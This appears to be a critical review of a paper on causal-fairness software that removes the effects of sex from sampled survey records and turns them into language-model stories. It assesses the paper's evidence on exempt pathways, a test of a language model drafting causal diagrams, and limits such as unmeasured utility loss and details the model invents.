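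The evidence for exemptions is weaker. In the synthetic population, removing everything except the pathways through education reduced the salary gap from 9.3 to 4.2 points. Removing only the non-exempt indirect effect should have lowered the total indirect effect, because sex also affects salary through employment without passing through education, and in the same direction. Instead, the total indirect effect rose slightly, from 7.0 to 7.3 points. The paper describes this as consistent with the exemption, but the measure combines exempt and non-exempt pathways, so it cannot show that the non-exempt effect was removed.

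A language model can draft the causal diagram for step 1 of the procedure, but people still have to settle what the variables mean. In a test that supplied only the variable names and the protected attribute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the reference diagram in 51 of 60 attempts, compared with 36 for the best open-weight model. Most of Astra's mismatches were defensible. For example, one diagram had the type of employer determining working hours, whereas the reference had hours influencing the type of employer.

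The method needs survey data that represent the relevant population. It also treats all confounders as a single block, so a user cannot permit age while excluding another background variable. When a user supplies facts about a real person, sex may already have influenced them. The software can either overwrite those facts or keep them and produce a profile that mixes real and adjusted values. Overwriting may be fine for invented applicants, but not for a real person's CV.

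The paper does not measure how much less useful the stories become when the software removes an effect, so readers cannot plot that loss against the gap. Its measurements also cover only the facts in the sampled record, not the details the language model adds to the story. In the paper's sample story, written after the software removed all effects of sex on salary, a woman called Martha enjoys gardening and works part-time as a library assistant. Her working hours and salary came from the record, but the language model added the gardening and the library.
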